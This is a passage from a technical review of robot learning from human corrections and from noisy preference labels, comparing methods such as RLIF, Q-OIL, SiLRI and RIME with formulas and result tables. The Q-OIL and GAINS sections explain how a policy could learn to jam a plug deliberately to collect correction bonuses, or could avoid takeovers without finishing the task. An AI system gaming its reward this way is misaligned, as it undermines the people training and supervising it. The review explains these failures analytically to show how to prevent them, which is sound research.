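| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | throughput more than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | throughput more than doubled |
| Boxes | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round | throughput doubled |

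The T-shirt result shows that the method can improve a policy with only outcome labels from people. Corrections were hard to give on this task because the robot was already nearly as fast as the operators. The largest gains came on tasks with many corrections, but these tasks also had more room for improvement. Amin and colleagues did not train on the same task with and without corrections, so their results don't show how much the corrections contributed to these gains.

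A fifth test might have shown how well RECAP works without interventions, but the paper's accounts of the training data conflict. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed, and RECAP raised its success rate to 97%. According to the main text, the training used no intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections and about 1,000 without.

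Amin and colleagues give corrections a limited role in their system. An intervention can show the policy how to avoid a large mistake or find a solution it wouldn't have tried. But it interrupts the task, and even expert operators can't provide corrections of constant quality or use them to improve finer points such as overall speed. The system has to rely on the robot's own attempts for those improvements.

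## Learning from corrections that are themselves flawed

HG-DAgger copies every correction, and RECAP marks every correction as good behaviour, so both assume that operators act well once they have the controls. HIL-SERL depends less on this assumption because its critic evaluates corrections by the task reward, but it still needs people to take over at useful moments. Researchers often test such methods with a program that replaces the operator and takes over according to a rule the designers find plausible, but recordings of real operators contradict some of the common rules.

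### How people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with steering robots, while they supervised a simulated arm learning with HIL-SERL. Each person supervised three robomimic tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, some 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to grade the behaviour.

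People took over when the robot had recently stopped making progress. Before takeovers, the estimated value had stayed flat or fallen over the last k steps, as measured by V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}). Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions in states where people intervened were about as good as its actions elsewhere. In the plug task, for example, an operator might watch the plug scrape around the socket for a while and then step in, even though no single scrape was a serious mistake.

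Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model of when people intervene. If the value has fallen by more than 0.158 over the last nine steps, the simulated operator takes over with probability 0.6, and otherwise with a lower probability. The fitted model therefore responds more to a decline than to a lack of progress. On held-out recordings, it predicted 61% of the real interventions, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place. A rule based on single bad actions scored 45% and 11%, and random guessing scored 8% on both measures. Recent progress is thus a better predictor than single bad actions, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained.

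The timing of some takeovers may be inconsistent. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second, between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Watching a video is easier than supervising a moving robot, so the timing of real takeovers may vary even more.

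The corrections were only moderately good. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's action in the same state between 51.8% and 69.9% of the time, depending on the participant. A coin toss would give 50%. They also scored whole takeovers by how quickly they brought the robot closer to the goal. A 20-step takeover that cuts the remaining distance from 50 steps to 40 scores 0.5, and a score of 1 matches an expert. Unsurprisingly, given that standard, 83% of takeovers scored below 1, but 30.1% scored below zero, which means they left the robot further from the goal.

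Corrections also did worse than demonstrations. The researchers estimated how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after the person's action and divided this by the estimate for the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. Taken literally, the figure for corrections means that a single small movement would triple the time to the goal even if an expert continued from there, which is hard to believe for most steps. The reference critic was probably trained on little data from the awkward positions in which people take over, or from strategies unlike its own, so the ratio may exaggerate how bad the corrections were. The other figures come from the same kind of estimate, so they share this weakness to some degree.

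People also often followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned. In the corrected states, the fully trained robot chose actions with values at least as high as the person's, although both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to the person and the robot solving the same task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An operator can't see which solution the robot has begun to learn, so a robot that copies the corrections may mix two incompatible grasps.

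### Penalising the step before a takeover

If people notice trouble more reliably than they fix it, an algorithm can learn from the takeover and disregard the quality of the correction. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, do this with a very simple reward:

r = −1 for the step just before a takeover, and 0 for every other step

There is no task reward. RLPD, the off-policy method that HIL-SERL also uses, trains on all transitions, including the person's, and learns behaviour that avoids takeovers. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. The penalty for the takeover lowers the value of whatever led to the emergency, so the car learns to keep its distance instead of copying the late braking.

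This requires takeovers to be more likely after bad actions than after good ones. In the paper's model, the operator has one policy for acting and a separate, possibly better, value function Q_judge for judging. They take over with probability p if

Q_judge(s, operator's action) > Q_judge(s, robot's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − p otherwise. Here δ is the operator's tolerance and p must be above 0.5. Under further assumptions, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible return V_best is at most

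RLIF: min(V_best − V_judge, V_best − V_operator) + δ·ε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: (V_best − V_operator) + δ·ε/(1 − γ)

V_operator is the return the operator would earn, V_judge is the return of the policy behind their judgment, and ε is how often the learned policy acts differently from these two (for DAgger, from the operator alone). Suppose the best return is 10, V_operator is 6 and V_judge is 9. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2, so the shortfall is at most 3 for RLIF and 6 for DAgger.

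RLIF's upper bound is lower, but that doesn't prove it will do better in practice. The proof also assumes that the operator's own actions would not trigger a takeover by the standard they judge with, so in each state those actions can fall short of that standard by at most δ. This excludes operators who judge much better than they act, even though the method should be most useful to them.

The simulated experiments do include such operators, and the table shows averages over operators of three skill levels. Results for the pen task are success rates in per cent, and those for the other two tasks are scores on which 100 is the level of a reference expert.

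| Task | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Best DAgger variant | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Walking on two legs | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 67.4 | 44.5 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 64.8 |

Luo, Dong and colleagues describe RLIF as two to three times better than the best DAgger variants, but their averages show it scoring 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 times as high as the best variant. The ratio reaches 2.8 on walking and 2.2 on hopping only when RLIF is compared with ordinary HG-DAgger. The advantage was largest with poor operators. When the operator on the hopping task scored 15% of what the expert did, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger 25.

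These simulated operators were very good at judging when to intervene, even when they acted badly. In the walking task, the value function that determined when to intervene was trained on expert-level data even when the operator's own policy was at 20%. Replacing it with one trained on data from a 10% policy cut RLIF's score with that operator from 102.9 to 33.6. This was still above HG-DAgger's 11.9, but most of the benefit had come from the quality of the judgment. The score of 90.9 for hopping with random takeovers suggests that something besides timing also helps. The replay buffer started with 50 expert recordings that carried no penalties, which may have made expert-like actions look better than others.

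Luo, Dong and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a person supervising. After about 20 minutes of training, the robot inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of attempts.

A robot trained only to avoid takeovers can escape penalties without finishing the task, by doing something that nobody bothers to correct. GAINS, Zhang and colleagues' method, rewards success as well as penalising the step before a takeover. Like RECAP's value function, its critic predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average. During practice, the robot compares several actions and takes the one with the highest returns in the lower part of its range. This suits inconsistent operators, because the same action may lead to a takeover one time and to success the next.

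### Rewarding corrections with two critics

Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their study, uses the person's actions as hints about where to explore. It adds a small bonus b to the reward for every step under human control, which makes the policy more likely to try similar actions. The policy can still abandon those actions if they don't lead to task reward.

The obvious approach, adding the bonus to the reward and training one critic, can teach the policy to make mistakes that bring the operator in. Suppose the plug is five steps from a clean insertion that earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the value of continuing correctly is 0.99⁴ = 0.96. If the robot jams the plug instead, the operator takes over for ten steps and finishes the insertion. The reward is then worth 0.90 at the moment of the mistake, but the ten corrected steps, at b = 0.1 each, add another 0.95. Once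 the critic has passed these bonuses back, jamming the plug has a value of 1.85, compared with 0.96 for inserting it cleanly.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn towards different targets:

task critic: r + γ·Q_task(s′,a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′,a′)

The policy shifts towards actions that the optimistic critic scores highly. Both targets, however, take the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. Each corrected step therefore gets only its own bonus of 0.1, and none of it is passed back to the step before the takeover. In the example, jamming is again worth at most 0.90, less than a clean insertion. The policy's training also includes a cloning term on the corrections, with a weight of 0.1.

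In a 20 × 20 grid navigation task, a single critic spread the bonus over all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. In the robomimic tasks, success with two critics hardly changed for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while the single-critic version did worse as the bonus grew. Most experiments used a bonus of only 0.025, which leaks less than the bonus in the example.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus disappears by itself, because corrected steps make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer once people stop intervening. That share can shrink slowly. If 2,000 of the first 8,000 steps are corrections and nobody intervenes again, corrections still make up 10% of the buffer at step 20,000.

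Mistakes can receive credit even without a bonus, for example when an operator rescues an attempt in HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) shows individual attempts in which HIL-SERL's critic assigned the poor actions before a takeover a value well above the return that followed. The paper's method, PACT, uses a model of task progress to find those actions and lowers their value.

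On real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of other methods on three tasks, with almost 30% less human effort. One person did all the supervising. The researchers then used Q-OIL to adjust the actions of a pretrained vision-language-action model that controls two arms, and compared it with the same system without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other method never succeeded. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in 7 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the other method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Q-OIL, the operator was in control for 18.1% of training steps on the backpack task, compared with 25.2% for the other method, and for 10.7% compared with 23.8% on the pouring task.

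Q-OIL's lead over the other methods was largest with the weakest corrections and shrank with better operators. When simulated corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive.

### Copying people where they are consistent

A cloning term with a fixed weight treats an operator's surest movements and clumsiest attempts alike. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that the two differ in how much they vary. When people hung a decorative knot on a hook, they all picked it up in much the same way, but their movements near the hook varied widely. The researchers' method, SiLRI, keeps the policy close to people's actions only where those actions agree:

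maximise the expected return, with ‖π(s) − h(s)‖ ≤ κ·σ(s) in every state

Here h(s) is the average human action in state s, σ(s) is how much human actions vary there, and κ is a constant that sets the tolerance. A network trained on the demonstrations and corrections estimates both h and σ.

The method enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ(s), a weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once it complies. Because the weight comes from a network that takes the state as input, it can differ from state to state. The policy's loss is

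[−Q(s,π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) − h(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

With λ = 4, imitation gets 80% of the weight and the critic 20%. With λ = 0.25, the shares are reversed. λ(s) rises when the squared distance between the policy's action and the average human action exceeds a tolerance of 6·σ(s) + 0.1. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5. If σ is 0.02, as it might be when people pick up the knot, the tolerance is 0.22 and the weight on imitation grows. If σ is 0.2, as it might be near the hook, the tolerance is 1.3 and the weight on the critic grows.

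Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight real tasks. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. HG-DAgger led during the first ten minutes but later fell to 40% on the knot task as poor corrections accumulated, while SiLRI reached 100% after an hour. On the bin-closing task, fixing λ at 0.5 gave an equally fast start, but performance then declined. Removing imitation delayed learning by about 13 minutes but led to a similar final result. Imitation therefore mainly saved time in this task, and imitating too rigidly for too long reduced performance.

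A skilled operator needed 99 steps per success when pushing a T-shaped block, and an unskilled operator needed 125. Over training runs with the two operators, SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74%, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63% and its results varied more. With only one run per operator, this is weak evidence that SiLRI works better with unskilled operators. The operators also followed written rules on when to intervene, so these tests don't show how well SiLRI works when interventions are erratically timed.

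However, people can be consistent and still give poor corrections. A cautious operator who always lifts the plug too high has a small σ, so SiLRI pulls the policy towards the detour. The same happens when people consistently use a different strategy from the robot's, as they did in the Q-OIL study.

### Hesitation, rejected actions and a fence

Other methods from 2026 change the label on a takeover, the way the policy uses the person's action, or the range of actions in which the policy may follow its critic.

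*ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots that people control with their whole body through motion capture. When taking over, the operator has to match the robot's posture, and even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress. ROVE therefore puts the penalty for failure at the end of this adjustment period instead of at its start, so that the fumbling counts as part of the failure rather than the recovery. Its value function weights errors unevenly, as IQL does, to favour the better outcomes in the data. Like RECAP, it labels actions as positive or negative for training, but it does not automatically label corrections as positive.

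Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% in wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% in putting bread into a toaster. ROVE had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that counted all corrections after the adjustment period as positive, although the two also trained their value functions differently. HG-DAgger did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its policy often hesitated too, so it had learned the operators' fumbling. The evidence for the placement of the penalty is weaker. With other settings equal, moving it to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% (13 of 20 attempts) to 50% (10 of 20).

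Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a correction as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot had proposed. The training loss includes

g(s)·(‖a − a_person‖ − ‖a − a_robot‖)

which moves the policy's current action a towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate g(s) sets the strength. In corrected states, it learns towards a sigmoid of Q(s,a_person) − Q(s,a), which is 0.60 if the person's action is better by 0.4, 0.50 if the two are equal and 0.40 if it is worse by 0.4. Values under a 0-or-1 reward can hardly differ by more than 1, so this target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. The gate thus weakens the influence of bad corrections but doesn't switch it off.

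OHP-RL did cope better than SiLRI with vague corrections. In one test, operators moved the arm away from danger but not back towards the right path. When the task was moving a sandbag, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. This makes sense because SiLRI uses the person's action as a target to match, and the way out of a dangerous position may not lead to the goal.

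*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a boundary around human actions and leaves the choice among actions inside it to the critic. A network scores how close an action is to what people did in similar situations. An action is inside the boundary if its score is at least 90% of the score of a reference action, which comes from a policy trained on successful human attempts. If an action is outside the boundary, the method sets its value below the reference action's, and the further outside it is, the lower the value. A separate loss keeps the critic from valuing the reference action below what human successes suggest. This helps early in long tasks, when the reward has not yet reached the first steps.

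In routing a cable with two branches, the full method reached 90% success after about 70 minutes. When the researchers added a penalty for deviating from the reference action inside the fence, success was 45%, though they trained each version only once. The fence does not always help. Without it, success in assembling gears rose from 95% to 100%, and attempts took about half as long.

### Comparing results across papers

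Several of these papers tested the same methods, so their results can be compared. The table shows success rates without human help, in per cent.

| Tests by | Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | Paper's new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Pushing a T-shaped block | 53 | 27 | 67 | SiLRI |
| Zhao and colleagues | Picking up a spoon | 87 | 47 | 87 | SiLRI |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hanging a knot | 53 | 0 | 100 | SiLRI |
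| Mo and colleagues | Pressing a bell | 64 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mo and colleagues | Pushing a ball | 26 | 36 | 46 | 70 |
| Mo and colleagues | Moving a sandbag | 12 | 16 | 66 | 68 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Pushing a T-shaped block | 87 | 17 | 55 | 100 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Unscrewing a cap | 77 | 2 | 37 | 100 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Inserting a plug | 5 | 0 | 0 | 92 |

The new method matches or outperforms the others in every row. HIL-SERL, which succeeded in every test attempt in its own paper, fails almost completely on three of these tasks, but the conditions were much harder. Zhao and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and left rotation unrestricted. They also trained for only about an hour on their harder tasks, whereas HIL-SERL had 2.5 hours for the USB connector in its original tests. A low score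 may therefore mean that a method learns the task slowly rather than that it can't learn it. Teams also know how to tune their own method better than the others.

The conflicting results for RLIF are harder to explain. RLIF clearly beat the DAgger family in its own tests. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found otherwise when they had four people supervise six algorithms on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the budget, while HG-DAgger made some progress.

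The limit on training steps is part of the explanation. RLIF's simulated tests ran for 500 attempts, in 100 rounds of five. The tests with people allowed 8,000 steps for lifting a cube and 12,000 for moving a can, and 12,000 steps are only 30 attempts if each lasts 400 steps. But RLIF also learned to insert a real peg in 20 minutes, which is at most 12,000 steps at ten steps per second. Those attempts lasted no more than 50 steps each, so the critic had to pass the penalty back over far fewer steps.

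RLIF's simulated operators also fit its reward unusually well. A bad action triggers the takeover almost immediately, so the penalty falls on the right step. If people react to the last nine steps, the penalised step may be no worse than the eight before it, and the critic needs more data to assign the penalty correctly across those steps. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Teegavarapu and colleagues also ran simulations in which single bad actions triggered takeovers, and those favoured HG-DAgger. HIL-SERL, which has no such penalty, also failed alongside RLIF. Both methods use corrections only as data for the critic, whereas HG-DAgger and Q-OIL move the policy directly towards what the person did, which helps most when there is little time.

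Zhang and colleagues got mixed results with RLIF in tests where every task gave a reward for success. RLIF did better than HIL-SERL at arranging boxes in simulation, where people chose when to intervene but a trained policy supplied the corrections. It did poorly with a real USB connector, probably because operators couldn't see the contact well and took over late or at the wrong moment. The timing of interventions can therefore add useful information to a task reward, but how useful it is depends on what the operator can see.

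Teegavarapu and colleagues offer further evidence that simulated operators matter. They ranked the six algorithms by final success with real people and again with each simulated operator. Only their progress-based model reproduced the human ranking exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.0. If all orders were equally likely, an exact match would occur by chance once in 720 times. But the six algorithms are not very different from one another. Three are versions of Q-OIL, one with the cloning term, one without it, and one with the bonus set to zero. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn, so their order at the bottom may be largely accidental, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking would lower the correlation to 0.94. The human ranking comes from only four people and two tasks. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences in success, so the model could get the order right and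 still badly misestimate how much human help each algorithm needs.

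## What mistaken human judgments do to learning

Ratings and comparisons contain mistakes too. Researchers often call all the problems with these judgments "noise", but only random slips largely cancel out over many answers, because they fall in both directions. For example, someone who has judged a hundred plug insertions may press the wrong button for the next one. If everyone prefers smooth movements, even when the plug misses the socket, the errors all fall in the same direction and more answers only repeat them. Learning can also go wrong when nobody makes a mistake, because the training program may assume that people add up the rewards in a clip when they actually judge how well placed the arm is at the end of the clip to finish the task.

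### What a random error costs

Suppose that careful people would prefer clip A to clip B with probability p, and that each answer has a probability e of coming out reversed. The data then favour A with probability

p′ = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)·(p − ½)

The reward model learns from the distance between p′ and 50%, and flips shrink this distance. With e = 0.2, a 60% preference looks like 56%. For near-even pairs, the random scatter in the average of n answers is about 1/(2√n), with or without flips. To make the weaker signal stand out as clearly as before, the scatter must shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which takes

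1/(1 − 2e)²

times as many answers. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50%, the answers carry no information.

Flipped answers increase the number of answers needed more when a pair is clear-cut. If 90% of careful answers would favour A, a 20% error rate multiplies the number needed by about 5.9, because careful answers to such a pair vary little and the flips add most of the variation.

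Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a matching rate for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With d parameters and n comparisons, their policy's shortfall is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n)

so keeping the bound constant again takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. The proof covers a simple class of policies and assumes that the program knows the flip rate.

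The bound also needs a modified loss, because the usual one takes the flipped data at face value. With e = 0.2, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%, and the difference in score that explains it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. For a 60% preference, the difference falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The better clip still scores higher, but the first difference is now 4.3 times the second instead of 5.4 times, and collecting more labels doesn't restore the proportions. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this with

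L_robust = [(1 − e)·L(given answer) − e·L(opposite answer)] / (1 − 2e)

When the loss is averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong answer cancel. The intended answer keeps a weight of [(1 − e)² − e²]/(1 − 2e) = 1, so the average loss is the same as with clean labels. In practice, they choose e by testing several values on held-out data. Their method did better than ordinary DPO on noisy data for film-review sentiment and for helpful and harmless answers. *CompassDPO* (2026) later flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety data set and found that this correction slowed the decline in performance, but the drop was still noticeable when more labels were flipped.

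### New pairs or repeated votes

A project with a fixed budget can ask about more pairs or ask several people about each pair. At an error rate of 20%, the majority of three independent votes is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

With three votes per pair, an error rate of 10.4% requires 1.6 times as many pairs as clean labels would, and so about 4.8 times as many votes. Single votes require only 2.8 times as many, so it is more efficient to label new pairs than to collect extra votes on the same ones. Under this model, the same is true at every error rate below 50%.

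There is some evidence for this outside reinforcement learning. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, found that, in image classification, labelling many examples once works better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly, provided that workers are reliable enough and unlabelled images cost almost nothing. Their algorithm can estimate a worker's reliability without repeated labels because someone who answers at random disagrees with the trained model more often than a careful worker does. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, with real raters, rating each document in a set once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

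The advantage disappears when new pairs are expensive, as they can be on a real robot, where somebody has to produce the clips. With the figures above, three votes per pair become cheaper once producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one judgment. Repeated votes can also help when workers are unreliable, according to earlier research that Khetan and colleagues cite. One possible reason is that a large network trained on few pairs may memorise wrong answers instead of averaging them out, so cleaner labels help more than the formula predicts.

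The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models people who err more often when two clips look alike, or when the difference depends on a detail such as a barely visible ball. If everyone overlooks the ball, neither collecting three votes on each pair nor labeling a thousand new pairs of the same kind corrects the mistake. Asking several people about a small sample of pairs is still useful because it shows how much they disagree.

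### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Most early experiments used a simulated teacher that always chose the clip with more true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less perfect teachers, each of which departs from this rule in one way:

- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers.
- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs. It picks the wrong clip 27% of the time when the sums differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5.
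- The short-sighted teacher multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get 65% of the weight.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer when both clips earn very little.
- The indifferent teacher calls a pair equal when the sums are close.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an on-policy method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, teachers that could skip comparisons or declare ties produced better results than the perfect teacher. A perfect teacher has to name a winner even when two clips are practically equal, so the reward model learns to separate scores that should be close.

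*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported results for PEBBLE with several of these teachers. The table shows average returns for the first two tasks and percentage success rates for the others.

| Task | Perfect | Indifferent | Skipping | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped-walk | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Button-press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
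| Hammer | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 |

The short-sighted teacher clearly lowered the average only in Walker-walk. In cyclic movements such as walking, the end of a clip usually resembles the rest, so a teacher that gives more weight to the end may do more harm in tasks where an early mistake decides the outcome. Each average comes from five runs that varied widely, so small differences mean little.

The mistaken teacher seems to do more damage than the formula implies, since flipping 10% of answers should require only 1.6 times as many labels. But that figure applies to pairs of clips that are nearly equally good, and this teacher also reverses answers when one clip is obviously better. The errors can also compound, because a wrong reward changes how the agent behaves, and its behaviour supplies the next clips.

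### Filtering suspect answers

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, compares each of the teacher's answers with the reward model's prediction. It measures the disagreement as −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the teacher's answer. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an answer that strongly contradicts the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

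Suppose this loss never exceeds ρ = 0.2 for correct answers. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−0.2) = 0.82, so a reversed answer gets at most 0.18 and has a loss of at least 1.71. Cheng and colleagues use an approximation of this limit plus a safety margin:

threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β·s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers trusted in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The wide margin at the start protects correct answers about behaviour that is new to the model. RIME trains on answers whose loss is below the threshold and sets aside the rest, except that it reverses and trains on any answer whose loss exceeds 6.9, which means P is below 0.001.

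A filter like this depends on having a sensible reward model from the start, so RIME first trains the model to predict PEBBLE's exploration reward. With 30% of answers flipped, RIME reached a return of 741 in Walker-walk, compared with 457 without this preparation and 431 for plain PEBBLE. In Button-press, the success rates were 80%, 65% and 22% respectively. Label smoothing, which replaces a firm answer with a slightly less certain one, made almost no difference, as Lee and colleagues had also found. RIME doesn't always help. On a running task, its average over five error rates was 602, while PEBBLE's was 605.

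Cheng and colleagues also varied the error rate and the number of labels separately, so their results provide a test of the exchange rate. In the table below, N is 500 labels for Walker-walk, 2,000 for Quadruped-walk and 10,000 for Button-press. The third column gives the equivalent number of clean labels, which is the number of labels multiplied by (1 − 2e)².

| Error rate | Labels | Clean equivalent | Walker-walk | Quadruped-walk | Button-press (%) |
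|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | N | 0.16 N | 493 | 117 | 39 |
| 30% | 2N | 0.32 N | 741 | 301 | 80 |
| 20% | N | 0.36 N | 806 | 400 | 92 |
| 10% | N | 0.64 N | 909 | 484 | 100 |
| 20% | 2N | 0.72 N | 894 | 477 | 93 |

Performance rises with the clean equivalent in all three tasks, except for small reversals between the last two rows. Doubling the labels at 30% gives nearly the same result as N labels at 20%, as the formula predicts. These results support the formula well, considering that it leaves out the filter and the feedback loop, but each figure again averages only five runs.

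*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), in which a program learned safety costs from comparisons, also found a sharper decline at 30%. The drop was pronounced in simulated robot navigation but much smaller in simulated driving. For language models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, which made roughly 25% of all labels wrong, since a random label is right about half the time. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, with larger losses on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety.

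Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students gave 100 answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to backflip, and nearly 40% of these contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random errors, the 100 answers would have been worth only 4 correct ones, far fewer than the 50 comparisons the PEBBLE team had used to teach a backflip. The disagreements were therefore probably not random. They may have fallen mostly on clips of nearly equal quality, where a wrong answer does little harm, or the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip from the experts.

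### Errors that more labels make worse

Suppose 55% of careful answers would favour clip A, but a shared liking for smooth movement lowers this to 45%. With 100 answers, A still wins a majority about 13% of the time by luck. With 1,000 answers, this happens less than once in a thousand times. More data has made the wrong result nearly certain. In general,

expected squared error = bias² + variance of one answer / n

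and only the second term shrinks as n grows. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) proves a version of this for DPO. Under random flips, the corrected method's shortfall falls in proportion to 1/√n. If part of the data can be corrupted in any way at all, the guarantee contains a bias term that no amount of data removes.

A filter like RIME's offers little protection here. The reward model learns the annotators' shared preference for smoothness as a general pattern, so biased answers match its predictions, and the filter may reject the answers of the few annotators who noticed that the plug had missed.

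*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common biases in language-model data. Comparing answers of similar length reduces the first bias, and fact-checking can expose the second. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's widely used data set of helpful and harmless answers are noisy. If labels were flipped independently at that rate, it would take about twenty of them to match one clean label. But the paper also notes that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a single error rate describes the data poorly. Some of these prompts may have no correct answer.

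Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers don't express a preference at all. People asked about values may invent an opinion on the spot or interpret the same question differently. In two data sets, the inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. With few annotators per prompt, removing anyone will change some majorities, but purely random inconsistency probably wouldn't shift the averages this far. The remaining annotators aren't necessarily right, since a person can hold a biased view consistently.

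*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compared human labels for a simulated robotic hand turning a pen with the task's true reward. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one data set and 55% in the other. The paper attributes this to noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless there were very few labels, the annotators were probably following a criterion that conflicts with the benchmark's reward. An "error rate" measured this way also depends on whether the reward function describes what people want.

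### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Even consistent and unbiased answers can mislead a program that interprets them wrongly. The usual preference model assumes that people compare the summed rewards of two clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. If V*(s) is the return from state s under the best policy, and actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

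regret(σ) = V*(first state) − [Σr over σ + V*(last state)]

The probability of preferring a clip then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the summed reward.

Suppose every step earns a reward of −1 until the plug is seated. Two 10-step clips both start 20 steps from success. In the first, the arm approaches the socket and ends 10 steps away, while in the second it wanders off and ends 30 steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −10, so the usual model predicts that people's preferences will split 50:50. The regret is −20 − (−10 − 10) = 0 for the first clip and −20 − (−10 − 30) = 20 for the second, so the regret model predicts that almost everyone will prefer the first.

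Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on summed reward don't guarantee this, for example because of the undetermined zero point described earlier. Perfectly consistent answers can also leave the size of the rewards unknown. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble earns either 11 or −10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers are identical. Occasional inconsistency would help, because people disagree more often about outcomes close in value.

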